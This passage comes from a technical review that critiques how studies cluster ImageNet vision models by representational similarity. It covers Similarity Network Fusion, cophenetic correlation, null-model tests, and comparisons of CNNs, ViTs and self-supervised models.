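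Suppose six models differ along only one dimension, at positions 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6. The gaps between neighbours grow slowly from 1.0 to 1.4, so there is no natural place to divide the models. Cutting the average-linkage tree into three clusters nevertheless gives three pairs of neighbouring models. Single linkage, applied to the same distances, adds one model at a time to a growing chain, so cutting its tree into three gives one group of four and two models on their own.

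Spectral clustering treats the table as a network whose links are the similarities. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, applied it to 69 ImageNet classifiers. They altered images very slightly so that one model would misclassify them (an adversarial attack), and counted how often the altered images also fooled another model. This similarity measure does not compare representations. They then computed the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $A$ is the table of similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row of $A$. They used ten eigenvectors of $L$ to give each model ten coordinates, which tend to place strongly linked models close together.

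Hwang and colleagues grouped the models in these coordinates by k-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns each model to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its models, and repeats the last two steps. The result depends on where the centres start, so they ran k-means 100 times and kept the run with the best fit. That guards against a bad start, but it does not test whether ten, the number of clusters they set in advance, was right.

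Hwang and colleagues described each cluster by the design features that were unusually common in it. These keywords can make a cluster seem more uniform than it is. One cluster has the keywords ReLU, batch normalisation, depthwise convolution, two-dimensional self-attention and an input size of 224 pixels. It includes a standard Vision Transformer with 32-pixel patches, which has only the input size from that list, according to the paper's table of model components.

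### Similarity Network Fusion

When Wu and colleagues clustered their models by one measure at a time, the groups were diffuse and differed between measures. They therefore combined all seven measures with Similarity Network Fusion (SNF), an existing method developed to combine different kinds of biological data about the same patients.

SNF first turns each measure's similarities into distances. To get the distance $Q_{ij}$ between models $i$ and $j$, Wu and colleagues average the pair's similarity scores in the two directions and subtract the result from one.

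A kernel then turns each distance into an affinity, which falls steeply as distance grows:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_{ij}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{Q_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_{ij}^2}\right), \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \mu\,\frac{\bar Q_i + \bar Q_j + Q_{ij}}{3}$$

Here $\bar Q_i$ is the average distance from model $i$ to its $K$ nearest neighbours, and $\mu$ is a constant. Wu and colleagues set $K$ to 5 and $\mu$ to 0.5. The width $\sigma_{ij}$ is larger in sparse regions, so a model there still has substantial affinities with its nearest neighbours.

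This step exaggerates the difference between families before SNF combines any measures. Wang and Goldenberg, two of SNF's developers, list as an advantage that the kernel strengthens the correlations between patients, which makes the later clustering easier. In the worked example, the within-family distance is 0.20 and the between-family distance is 0.40. If every $\bar Q_i$ is 0.20, the affinities are 0.54 and 0.033. The ratio of within-family to between-family similarity therefore rises from 1.3 to 16, and the contrastive ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.88.

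The size of the effect depends heavily on $\mu$. *Fused multi-modal similarity network as prior in guiding brain imaging genetic association* gives a recommended range of 0.3 to 0.8 for a slightly different form of the kernel. Over that range, the ratio of 16 in the example would fall from about 1,400 to 3.5. *A novel approach for data integration and disease subtyping* (2017) also found SNF very sensitive to its parameters when clustering gene-expression data, though that paper proposes a competing method.

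For each measure, SNF next builds two matrices from the affinities. The full matrix $P$ contains every affinity, rescaled so that models with many strong links do not dominate. The sparse matrix $S$ keeps each model's links to only its $K$ nearest neighbours, with weights that sum to one for each model.

The measures then exchange information, in a step that Wu and colleagues call message passing. Each measure's full matrix is replaced using the average $\bar P$ of the other measures' full matrices:

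$$P_{ij} \;\leftarrow\; \sum_{k}\sum_{l} S_{ik}\, S_{jl}\, \bar P_{kl}$$

The new affinity between two models is a weighted average of the affinities between the neighbours of one and the neighbours of the other. Two models therefore become similar if their neighbours are similar, even if their direct similarity was modest. Wu and colleagues also add a constant to the diagonal in each round to keep the calculation stable. After a set number of rounds, they average the seven matrices into one and build a dendrogram from it.

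Fusion can raise $d'$ partly by shrinking the spread. For example, if two families have six models each, and every model's five neighbours are the other members of its family, with equal weights, then one round replaces each affinity between the families with an average of 25 of the 36 original ones. Any two of these averages share most of their entries, so they are nearly equal. Affinities within each family also become nearly equal. If the original affinities varied independently around their means, a single round would cut the spread to about a tenth, and $d'$ would rise about tenfold even if the gap between the means stayed the same.

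Wu and colleagues report that the average $d'$ rose from 3.95 for the best single measure to 12.42 after fusion. The increase is evidence of family structure, since it requires families to show up as neighbourhoods, but it does not mean that the families are three times as distinct as they seemed. The SNF update does not distinguish noise from real differences between members of a family, such as depth or training recipe. Removing noise is an improvement, but fusion may also hide those real differences.

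Agreement between the measures after fusion is not independent confirmation either, because each round of SNF makes the matrices more similar to one another, according to the documentation for *snf.compute.snf* in snfpy, a Python implementation. SNF's original biological applications used matrices from separate laboratory measurements, such as gene expression and DNA methylation. Wu and colleagues computed their seven matrices by applying different formulas to the same activations, so an artefact in the activations could appear in all seven. Two of the formulas, RSA and CKA, are also nearly the same.

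The number of neighbours, $K$, is also a problem. Four of the six families have only four models, so each model in them has just three relatives, and at $K = 5$ at least one of its neighbours must come from another family. The sample has only two MAE models, so most of an MAE model's neighbours must come from other families. This may be partly why the fused dendrogram groups MAE with ConvNeXt and Swin. Rerunning the fusion with $K$ at 2 or 3, or with more MAE models, would show how much it contributes.

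### Whether the clusters are real

Cormack stated the basic problem in *A Review of Classification*: "All collections of entities can be dissected: not all can be classified." Dissection cuts a collection into parts, and classification requires those parts to be separated from one another. Clustering algorithms dissect the data whether or not such separation exists. K-means returns ten clusters when set to find ten, and a dendrogram has branches for any data, as it did for the six evenly spread models.

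Some methods choose the number of clusters from the data. The method in snfpy's *User guide* uses the largest gap between successive eigenvalues of the Laplacian. But some gap is always the largest, so this alone can't show that the population is divided into clusters.

Wu and colleagues support their dendrograms with the cophenetic correlation. The cophenetic distance between two models is the height at which the tree first joins them, and the coefficient is the Pearson correlation between these heights and the distances used for clustering. It tests how well the tree summarizes those distances, not whether the models form clusters.

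For the six models on a line, average linkage gives a mediocre cophenetic correlation of 0.68. Moving the last model from position 6 to position 20 raises it to 0.99, even though the other five still form the same continuum. Most of the variation in distance now comes from the gap between those five and the outlier, which the tree represents well. A single outlier can therefore produce a high coefficient. The coefficient also depends on the linkage method. *Versatile linkage* (2019) found higher coefficients for average-type linkages than for the others it tested.

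Wu and colleagues report a higher cophenetic correlation for the fused matrix than for any single measure, and conclude that the fused clustering reflects the pairwise similarities more faithfully. But the coefficient measures how well each tree fits the matrix that produced it, and fusion has already smoothed the similarities in the fused matrix. The higher correlation therefore shows that the fused matrix is more tree-like. Showing that the fused tree is more faithful to the models would require correlating its heights with the original seven sets of distances.

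A better test compares the real result with results from a null population built to have no clusters. In *M3C*, John, Watson and colleagues (2020) did this for patient data. They simulated datasets from a single Gaussian cloud with the same correlations between genes as the real data, then clustered both in the same way. On structureless data, one popular method selected ten clusters, the maximum allowed, and a method that uses the cophenetic coefficient selected two. Of seven published datasets they rechecked, two showed no significant evidence of any clusters, although the original studies had each reported seven subtypes. One of those two studies, on lupus, had found its subtypes by cutting the dendrogram from hierarchical clustering.

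Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, followed the approach of an earlier study that had used hierarchical clustering to divide depressed patients into four types. The procedure suggested three clusters in their own 187 patients, but the clustering was no stronger than one would expect from a single continuous distribution.

The equivalent test for vision models would simulate many populations of 35 models from one continuous distribution, with the same overall variation as the real models, and run each population through the entire procedure, including fusion. The kernel and message passing used in fusion sharpen contrasts by design, so judging a fused silhouette or cophenetic coefficient requires knowing what values fusion produces from a continuum. With only 35 models, the test might miss real clusters, so a negative result would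 not prove that the models form a continuum.

Shuffling the family labels tests the weaker claim that models in the same family are more alike than chance predicts. Models spread along a continuum could easily pass this test if family had some influence on their positions. The shuffle also has to reassign labels to whole models rather than to individual pairs, because pairs that share a model are not independent. Eight models can be split into two groups of four in only 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value for two families of that size is about 0.03.

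Resampling shows whether the clusters depend on particular models. The researcher removes one model, or a fifth of them, clusters the rest, and compares the new groups with the old. The usual score is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* combined resampling with null tests. Its two- and three-cluster solutions had significantly higher silhouette scores than both Gaussian and shuffled data, in the original sample and in a second one. In the original sample, the index stayed above 0.75 when one person was left out and above 0.70 when a fifth of the people were left out. Researchers surveying vision models could run the same checks with little extra work, since the similarity tables already exist.

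Leaving out one model at a time would be too weak a test for Wu and colleagues' sample, because many of the models are closely related. Eight of the 14 supervised CNNs are versions of VGG (four depths, each with and without batch normalisation), so removing one leaves seven near-copies. Removing all the VGGs at once, or keeping only one model from each design, would be more informative.

The choice of models can also create gaps. A survey that includes only classic CNNs and plain Vision Transformers may find two clusters because it left out the models in between. Hybrids such as ConvNeXt and Swin, or CNNs trained with newer recipes, could fill the gap. Public checkpoints are not a random sample of possible networks, so an empty region may be one that developers have had no reason to explore.

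Training each design from several random seeds would show how much models differ by chance. Hwang and colleagues trained 21 copies of a ResNet-50 from different random starting weights. Attacks on one copy fooled another about 69% of the time, compared with about 15% for pairs of the 69 architectures, so the differences between architectures were far larger than the noise from training. Wu and colleagues have only one checkpoint of each design, so they can't make this comparison for representations.

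Varying the analysis itself is also worthwhile. *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis* ran many defensible versions of one cluster analysis on data from depressed patients. The number of clusters differed across versions, and many versions found clusters even in data with no structure. For vision models, the versions would vary in linkage, similarity measure, $K$ and $\mu$. Clusters that appeared in most versions would be much more convincing than those that appeared under only one combination of these choices.

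### Choosing a measure because it separates families

Wu and colleagues rank similarity measures by how well they separate model families. They then treat the best measures' separation of families as evidence about the models, describing geometry and unit tuning as "fingerprints" of model families. Each step is reasonable alone, but together they are circular, because measures selected for separating families will separate them however distinct the families actually are.

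The depression research contains a more extreme case of the same mistake. According to Dinga and colleagues, the earlier study selected fewer than 200 of roughly 35,000 brain-connectivity features because they correlated with symptoms, then tested whether they were related to symptoms, without correcting for the selection. Choosing among seven similarity measures inflates the result far less. If all seven were equally good and differed only by chance, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 1.35 standard deviations on average, too little to plausibly explain a $d'$ near 4.

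The more serious problem is that a measure scores poorly even if it correctly shows that families have converged. Linear predictivity separates the families poorly, and Wu and colleagues' 2026 paper leaves open whether this reflects convergence, the limits of the measures or the demands of the task. Their 2025 paper lists as a limitation that they are "using human intuitions to impose a desideratum".

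The circularity affects some results more than others. Neither SNF nor hierarchical clustering uses the family labels, and the fused dendrogram departs from them in places, most notably by grouping self-supervised CNNs and Transformers together. A preference for measures that separate families cannot easily explain a cluster that merges two of them. The doubts about neighbourhood size, null populations and choice of models still apply to this cluster, but the circularity is less of a concern here than for the finding that supervised CNNs and supervised Vision Transformers form separate clusters.

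Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing the measure on other grounds, such as how well it tracks behaviour or how reliably it matches networks that differ only in their random seed. They could also choose the measure using some families and test separability on others, for instance by selecting it on supervised CNNs and Transformers and applying it unchanged to self-supervised models.

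## What large comparisons of ImageNet-trained models found

Four surveys compare enough vision models to detect groupings by family, but their conclusions differ. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics* (revised and retitled in February 2026), reported that self-supervised models group together even when their architectures differ. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, also found groups by training objective and none by architecture. But Hwang and colleagues, in a study first posted in 2022, found that architecture had the largest effect, and Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, called architectural family the primary predictor of similarity.

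| Survey | Models | Images | Basis of comparison | What the groups followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 35, all trained on ImageNet-1k | 50,000 from ImageNet, plus three other sets | Penultimate layer, by seven measures and their fusion | Architecture among supervised models, objective among most self-supervised ones |
| Ciernik and colleagues | 64, of which 37 trained on ImageNet-1k | 23 datasets, up to 10,000 images each | Final features, mainly by linear CKA | Objective |
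| Hwang and colleagues | 69 ImageNet classifiers | 5,000 from ImageNet | Shared vulnerability to altered images | Architecture, including the input layer |
| Sirikova and Chan | 8 designs, some in several versions | 5,000 from CIFAR-10, enlarged | CKA and Procrustes | Architecture |

The surveys' findings conflict less than they appear to. Hwang and colleagues' 69 models were all trained with labels, so they could not have grouped by training objective, and Sirikova and Chan included no self-supervised CNN. The surveys also measured different properties on different images.

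### How well each measure separates the families

Wu and colleagues sorted their 35 models into six families and calculated $d'$ for every similarity measure:

| Measure | $d'$ | Silhouette | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | | |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 | | |
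| SVCCA | 1.02 | | |
| All seven, fused | 12.42 | | |

The $d'$ values come from the 2026 revision. The other two columns come from the workshop paper by Wu and colleagues, which applied four of the measures to the same 35 models. In the 2025 version, $d'$ was 3.03 for Procrustes, 2.02 for linear predictivity and 11.84 for the fused matrix, so the revision did not change the order. The fused value is hard to compare with the others because fusion both widens the gap and shrinks the spread.

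Among the three measures that fit a map between units, those that allow a freer map separate families less well. Wu and colleagues infer that geometry and the tuning of single units are specific to families, while linearly accessible information is more widely shared. The results are consistent with this, but the difference is one of degree, because linear predictivity still separates families with a $d'$ above 2, which they treat as strong discrimination, and a ROC-AUC of 0.81, well above chance.

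The low values for the two CCA measures are harder to interpret. Kornblith and colleagues had found that such measures often failed to match corresponding layers in two copies of one network. A measure that fails to distinguish layers may also fail to distinguish families, whether or not the families share their linear content.

The silhouette for RSA is nearly twice that for soft matching, although the two have similar $d'$ values. This difference may be mostly due to scale, since the silhouette is higher for measures whose values are high overall. Soft matching probably gives lower scores than RSA generally, because single units in different networks rarely correlate strongly.

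The workshop paper describes RSA with Spearman correlation and the later paper with Pearson correlation, yet both report a $d'$ of 3.95 and a silhouette of 0.56. Either the choice of correlation made no difference to two decimal places, or one of the descriptions is inaccurate.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern of separability on three other image sets: the Ecoset validation set, which has 28,250 photographs in 565 classes, and the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets, which have 10,000 small images each. They also report that RSA and soft matching reliably separate supervised CNNs from self-supervised ones. This suggests that the training objective can affect representations even when the architecture type stays the same, although the supervised CNNs are mostly VGGs and the self-supervised ones are all ResNet-50s.

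### The fused clusters and the position of MAE

Separability scores rely on known family labels. Wu and colleagues also clustered the models without labels, using one similarity measure at a time, and the resulting groups were blurry. RSA mainly divided CNNs from Transformers. Soft matching worked less well for models that were neither CNNs nor supervised. Procrustes and linear predictivity gave most pairs of models similar scores, so no distinct clusters emerged, and the CCA measures showed no coherent structure.

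The fused matrix gave much sharper groups:

- Supervised CNNs and supervised ViTs formed separate clusters, with the ResNets together and the VGGs together among the CNNs.
- Self-supervised ResNets grouped with self-supervised ViTs rather than with supervised ResNets.
- ConvNeXt and Swin, the two hybrid designs, grouped with the masked autoencoders (MAE).

Wu and colleagues write that all self-supervised models form a unified cluster, but this can't be right if MAE groups with the hybrids. If the MAE models join ConvNeXt and Swin in the dendrogram before they join DINO and MoCo, any branch that holds all nine self-supervised models also holds the supervised hybrids. The caption to the fused dendrogram is more accurate, listing MAE with the hybrids and giving DINO ViTs and self-supervised CNNs as examples of the other self-supervised models that form coherent groups.

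The cluster that crosses architectures contains seven models: four ResNet-50s (MoCo, DINO, SwAV and Barlow Twins) and three ViTs (two DINO and one MoCo). All seven learned by making the outputs for two views of an image agree in some way. The two MAE models also learned without labels, but they did so by filling in missing pixels, and they fell outside the cluster. It is therefore more accurate to say that view-matching models group together across architectures than to say that all models trained without labels do.

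It is less clear whether MAE belongs with the hybrids. *Teaching Matters* (2022), a study of ViTs trained in different ways, compared their class tokens and patch tokens in the last layer. The class tokens of DINO and MoCo formed one group, while those of MAE and BEiT, which both learn by predicting hidden patches, formed another. But MAE's patch tokens were highly similar to those of DINO and MoCo. Wu and colleagues averaged the patch tokens, so this evidence suggests MAE should be close to the other self-supervised ViTs in their comparison.

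Both results could still be true. *Teaching Matters* compared only ViTs, so it can't show whether MAE is even closer to ConvNeXt or Swin than to DINO. Averaging the patches also discards information about how features vary across the image. But the tree includes only two MAE models and relies on a fusion step that uses five neighbours, so the position of those models is weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' interpretation that masked reconstruction and modernised architectures lead to similar computational solutions.

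The neighbourhood size is less of a problem for the view-matching cluster. It also forces each self-supervised ResNet to link to models outside its family, but those could have been supervised ResNets, which have the same architecture. It is therefore informative that the self-supervised ResNets clustered with self-supervised ViTs instead.

A bigger concern is that the self-supervised models clustered differently on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, while the supervised models clustered as before. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they may be a poor test of networks trained on full-size photographs. The cluster that crosses architectures is the survey's most striking result, but it was less stable across these datasets than the separation of supervised CNNs from supervised ViTs.

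### Groups by objective in a wider sample

Ciernik and colleagues compared a more varied set of 64 models: 30 supervised, 20 self-supervised, and 14 image-text models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with their captions. Of these, 37 were trained on ImageNet-1k and the rest on larger datasets, some with billions of captioned images. They computed linear CKA for every pair of models on each of 23 probe datasets, which ranged from ordinary photographs to satellite images and medical scans.

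Ciernik and colleagues looked for groups using t-SNE, which places items on a plane so that similar ones tend to be close together. They made one map each for ImageNet, photographs of flowers, and microscope images of tissue. In all three maps, the image-text models formed a distinct group, and so did most of the self-supervised models. When they coloured the same maps by architecture or model size, they saw no obvious groups.

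This is decent evidence that the training objective matters, but it doesn't properly test for clustering, because Ciernik and colleagues judged the t-SNE maps by eye and t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups. They also point out that objective and training data overlap heavily in their sample, so the image-text models may group together partly because of their training data.

The paper's title refers to a different result, on whether models that are alike on one dataset are also alike on another. The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, and each pair has a similarity score on each dataset. Ciernik and colleagues correlated these scores between every two datasets and found an average correlation of 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Squaring the average gives 0.57, so similarities on one dataset typically account for a little over half of the variation in similarities on another. ImageNet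 comparisons are therefore a useful but far from complete guide to how models compare on other images.

Similarities among self-supervised models correlated most strongly across datasets, and those between supervised and image-text models correlated least. Architecture made little difference, though similarities between a CNN and a Transformer were slightly less consistent. Training objective remained the main factor when Ciernik and colleagues used RSA or a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours. It was also the main factor when they compared the rest of the sample with six reference models, a ResNet-50 and a large ViT for each of the three objectives.

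However, a group of models can score as consistent even if its members are very unlike one another, as long as the same pairs are relatively alike on every dataset. On individual datasets, the self-supervised models were less similar to one another than the image-text models were. The title result therefore does not show that the training objective determines which models are alike. The t-SNE maps are the paper's most direct evidence on that question.

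Ciernik and colleagues mention that the self-supervised models may also be consistent partly because they are so varied. They include ResNets trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or predict how far an image had been rotated, as well as DINOv2, a much larger-scale successor to DINO. When some pairs of models are very similar and others very different, their ranking by similarity is hard to change, which raises the correlation.

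Similarity between models varied most across datasets for pairs with middling average similarity, and varied little for pairs with very high or very low averages. A model near the border between two clusters probably has many middling similarities, so it could switch clusters from one dataset to another even if most similarities between models stayed much the same.

### Groups by architecture

Hwang and colleagues chose classifiers with ImageNet accuracies between 79% and 83%, so that large differences in accuracy could not explain the groups. They also left out models trained on extra data or with unusual methods. For each pair of models, they measured how often tiny image changes designed to fool one also fooled the other.

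They then described every model by 13 design features and trained a regression model to predict how similar two models are from the features that differ between them. Base architecture (CNN, Transformer or another type) mattered most. The design of the stem (the first layer to process the pixels) and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalisation, activation functions and the presence of attention. Depthwise convolution, which applies each kernel to a single channel, had little effect.

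The clusters reflect more of a model's architecture than whether it is a CNN or a Transformer. One cluster contains several plain ViTs along with ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, which have no self-attention but also start by cutting the image into 16-pixel patches. Another contains Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, the smallest standard versions of the two hybrids. Swin-T uses attention and ConvNeXt-T uses convolution, but both start with 4-pixel patches and use the same type of normalisation and activation function. Ordinary ResNets and their close relatives form another cluster.

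Hwang and colleagues also trained or collected many versions of the same architecture to see how much training matters. Their score is the natural logarithm of the percentage of attacks that transfer, so identical models would score about 4.6. The table gives the average scores, with the percentages in brackets.

| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | Small ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
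| Optimiser settings, such as learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average between different architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. Changing the training regime therefore made models much less alike than changing the random seed did, and changing the architecture had an even larger effect.

The 22 ResNet-50s in the "training regime" row differ mainly in their supervised recipes, such as data augmentation and length of training. Two were also trained on unlabelled or weakly labelled images, but none came from a purely self-supervised method like DINO. The row therefore mostly shows that recipes matter, and it doesn't compare the effect of architecture with that of objective. Differences in recipe could also mislead any survey that compares public checkpoints.

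The ViT column is more relevant because three of the seven small ViTs were trained with self-supervised methods (MoCo, MAE and BYOL, another view-matching method). Of the 21 pairs, 12 match a self-supervised model with one of the others, yet the average similarity was still higher than between architectures. This favours architecture over training method as the explanation, at least for this measure. But the self-supervised ViTs must have had a classifier added before Hwang and colleagues could attack their class decisions. If this involved retraining the whole network on labels, it could have erased some of the difference between them and the other ViTs.

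Sirikova and Chan compared far fewer models. Their CNNs were versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 that were trained on ImageNet, trained on CIFAR-10, or left with random weights. Their Transformers were two tiny supervised ViTs, DINOv2, and the image encoders of three image-text systems (CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA). In heatmaps of CKA and Procrustes scores, the Transformers formed a tight block, the CNNs formed a looser one, and similarity between the two was low. Sirikova and Chan attribute the similarity among the Transformers to a representational format that self-attention imposes.

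The heatmaps show that a supervised ViT can resemble DINOv2 and CLIP more than it resembles a supervised ResNet. But they can't show that self-attention is the reason, because every self-supervised or image-text model in the sample was a Transformer. The looseness of the CNN block is also unsurprising, since there is little reason to expect a trained ResNet and an untrained one to arrange images alike despite their shared architecture. Sirikova and Chan warn against relying on one measure. In a later comparison on 2,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set built to resemble ImageNet, CKA and Procrustes diverged significantly for 4 of 21 model pairs.

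### How far measures and images explain the disagreement

The choice of measure affects the answer even within one survey. Wu and colleagues used the same models, images and layers for both analyses, but the RSA results divide mainly by architecture, while the fused matrix groups self-supervised ResNets with self-supervised ViTs. The fused similarities agree only moderately with those of any single measure, so the fused tree isn't just a clearer version of the RSA tree. If the survey had included only the RSA clustering, it would probably count as evidence that models cluster mainly by architecture.

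Most pairs of models are about equally similar by linear predictivity, so researchers who used only this measure might conclude that there are no clear families. This is consistent with the geometric results, because two networks can contain much the same linearly readable information but differ in how much variance each part of it accounts for.

Decision behaviour differs from both, and it depends on which decisions one compares. Bo and colleagues found that behaviour on ordinary images barely distinguished CNNs from Transformers. Hwang and colleagues likewise argue that recent networks' predictions are too similar to be informative, which is one reason they used attacks instead. Two models can label nearly all photographs alike and still be vulnerable to different changes in the pixels.

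Attacks can be expected to emphasise architecture. The attacker finds harmful changes by tracing the output back through every layer to the pixels, so the wiring of the whole network can affect the result. The penultimate layer is close to the end of the network, where the training objective applies, so its geometry should reflect the objective more strongly than shared vulnerability does. No survey has tested this directly on one set of models.

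The input stage may also matter partly for reasons specific to attacks. The stem processes the altered pixels first, and models that cut the image into the same patches could share weaknesses for that reason alone. When two models take different input sizes, Hwang and colleagues resize the attacked image, which may weaken the attack and make the models look less alike. That could explain part of the effect of resolution.

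Ciernik and colleagues found that the relationship between representational similarity and accuracy depends on the images. On single-domain datasets such as flowers or pets, pairs of models with less similar representations also tended to differ more in accuracy. This relationship was weakest on ImageNet, out of 23 datasets, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations there. They suggest that ImageNet photographs contain so many usable cues, including backgrounds, that networks can classify them accurately in several ways. If so, ImageNet may be particularly good for revealing differences between families, and surveys that use it may overstate how large those differences are on other images.

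The choice of images matters for the architecture result too. Sirikova and Chan justify their use of CIFAR-10 partly by saying that CKA is relatively insensitive to the input distribution. Ciernik and colleagues' results contradict this. For example, many supervised models were similar to one another on photographs of pets but dissimilar on ImageNet. They also singled out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as datasets where model similarities agreed poorly with those on ImageNet. This fits the change that Wu and colleagues saw in their self-supervised clusters. Sirikova and Chan's heatmaps therefore can't show how the same models would group on ImageNet.

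The surveys seem to conflict over which models are most sensitive to the choice of images. Ciernik and colleagues found that self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities and that supervised models were much less consistent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the supervised clusters stayed the same on CIFAR while the self-supervised ones changed. Both findings can be true, because a correlation over all pairs can remain high while a few borderline models change clusters. Wu and colleagues had only nine self-supervised models, so a few such changes would be enough to alter their tree.

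Ciernik and colleagues found that models grouped by training objective, while Sirikova and Chan found that they grouped by architecture. Both teams used linear CKA, so differences in measure can't explain all of the disagreement between studies. The choice of images may be part of the reason, but the choice of models is probably more important here, since only Ciernik and colleagues had self-supervised CNNs to compare with self-supervised Transformers.

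The surveys also label architecture differently. Ciernik and colleagues used two categories, grouping ConvNeXt with the CNNs and Swin with the Transformers. If ConvNeXt and Swin are close together, as two other surveys found, colouring a map by these categories understates the importance of architecture. This can't account for the whole result, because only six of the 64 models were ConvNeXts or Swins.

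The surveys also took representations from different ViT tokens. Ciernik and colleagues used the class token, while Wu and colleagues averaged the patch tokens. In *Teaching Matters*, this choice changed which models were most similar to MAE. Depth could also matter. When Wu and colleagues compared similarity tables from three depths, soft matching and the fused matrix gave the most consistent results. CKA, which Ciernik and colleagues and Sirikova and Chan used, was among the less consistent measures.

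The similarity between ConvNeXt and Swin is the finding best supported across methods. Wu and colleagues found it in the fused representations, and Hwang and colleagues found it in shared vulnerability to attacks, using a larger sample of models and a different clustering algorithm. Both results are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one measure. The similarity could still come from the training recipe, because ConvNeXt's developers used one close to Swin's.

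Researchers could resolve much of the remaining disagreement without training any new models. About half of Wu and colleagues' 35 designs also appear in the sample of Ciernik and colleagues, who have published their code and data. Comparing the shared designs on both datasets (ImageNet and CIFAR-10), with both measures (RSA and attack transfer) and both ways of reading a ViT, would show how much each choice contributes to the disagreement. The attack comparison would require adding a classifier to each self-supervised model, preferably without changing the model's existing weights.

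## What architecture does to a representation

Most of the surveys compared networks at a single layer near the end, so they could show that CNNs and Transformers differ but not how the difference arises. Layer-by-layer studies follow the representation from the pixels onwards, so they can show which parts of the architecture affect it and whether the effect lasts until the penultimate layer.

### Where the designs differ

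| For a 224-pixel image | ResNet-50 | ViT-Small | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Overlapping 7×7 kernels, then pooling | Separate 16×16 patches | Separate 4×4 patches | Separate 4×4 patches |
| Mixing across space | 3×3 convolution | Attention over all patches | 7×7 convolution | Attention within 7×7 windows |
| Positions in the last layer | 49 | 196, plus a class token | 49 | 49 |
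| Normalisation | Batch | Layer | Layer | Layer |
| Usual final vector | Average over positions | Class token or average | Average over positions | Average over positions |

At the end of a ResNet-50's first stage, each unit depends on only a 35-by-35-pixel square, so it can represent only local structure. A ViT has no such limit. It also keeps one token per patch through its last layer, while the ResNet loses fine location as its grid shrinks.

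ViTs and ResNets both have residual connections, but a ViT's representation keeps the same shape from block to block, so a token's original content can pass through the whole network. In a ResNet, the resolution and width change when a new stage begins, so the shortcut there needs its own weights to reshape its input.

Batch normalisation rescales each feature using statistics from many images, and is a fixed operation after training. Layer normalisation rescales each token using the mean and variance of its own features, which removes most differences in vector length between images. A ViT's final class token therefore differs between images mainly in direction, while a ResNet's pooled vector can also differ in length. Linear CKA is sensitive to these differences in length. Wu and colleagues used correlation-based RSA, which isn't sensitive to them, and still found a division between CNNs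 and Transformers, so length alone can't explain it.

The stem limits which details reach the later layers. A 16×16 colour patch contains 768 numbers, and ViT-Small compresses them to 384 in one linear step. The stem was among the features that mattered most in Hwang and colleagues' attack study.

ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T differ in only one row of the table, how they mix information across space. If the rest of the architecture matters more than the choice between convolution and attention, the two models should have similar representations. Two of the surveys found that they do.

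### ViTs and ResNets, layer by layer

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) made the founding comparison in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, using two ResNets and four ViTs, mostly trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. They computed CKA between every pair of layers, using 10,240 images at a time and averaging over 20 repeats. In a name such as ViT-L/16, the letter gives the model's size (Base, Large or Huge) and the number gives the patch width.

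Early and late layers had similar representations within each ViT but were much less similar within each ResNet, where the layers divided into stages. When Raghu and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with the two largest ViTs, the lower half of the ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of each ViT, and the rest of the ResNet matched the next third. A ViT therefore needs fewer layers to reach a comparable representation.

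The last third of these large ViTs was less similar to every ResNet layer. Raghu and colleagues think this is because those layers mainly process the class token, which a ResNet lacks. When they compared the smaller ViT-B/32 with a ResNet-50, however, the two models were most similar in their upper layers. So whether the architectures still differed clearly in their final layers depended on the model's size.

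Raghu and colleagues examined how early a ViT uses distant information. For each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer), they averaged the distance between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by attention. The lowest layers had both local and global heads, while all heads in the highest layers were global.

A further experiment tested whether global heads produce different features. It compared the output of subsets of heads in the first block, ranging from the most local to the most global, with the early layers of a ResNet. Similarity fell steadily as the heads became more global. This is good evidence that early access to distant patches changes what a network represents, at least in its first layers.

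But the architecture allows this mixture of heads without guaranteeing it. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate. ViT-B/32 did learn local heads on ImageNet. Two ViTs with the same type of architecture can therefore process an image quite differently in their early layers, depending on their size and training data.

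The amount of data also affected late layers more than early ones. Raghu and colleagues compared ViTs trained on parts of JFT-300M with ViTs trained on all of it. With only 3% of the images, the lower layers were already very similar to those of the full-data model. The upper layers needed much more data to become similar, especially in the larger model. This is another reason to restrict a survey of penultimate layers to models trained on the same dataset, since differences in training data have the most influence on late layers.

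### Skip connections and the final readout

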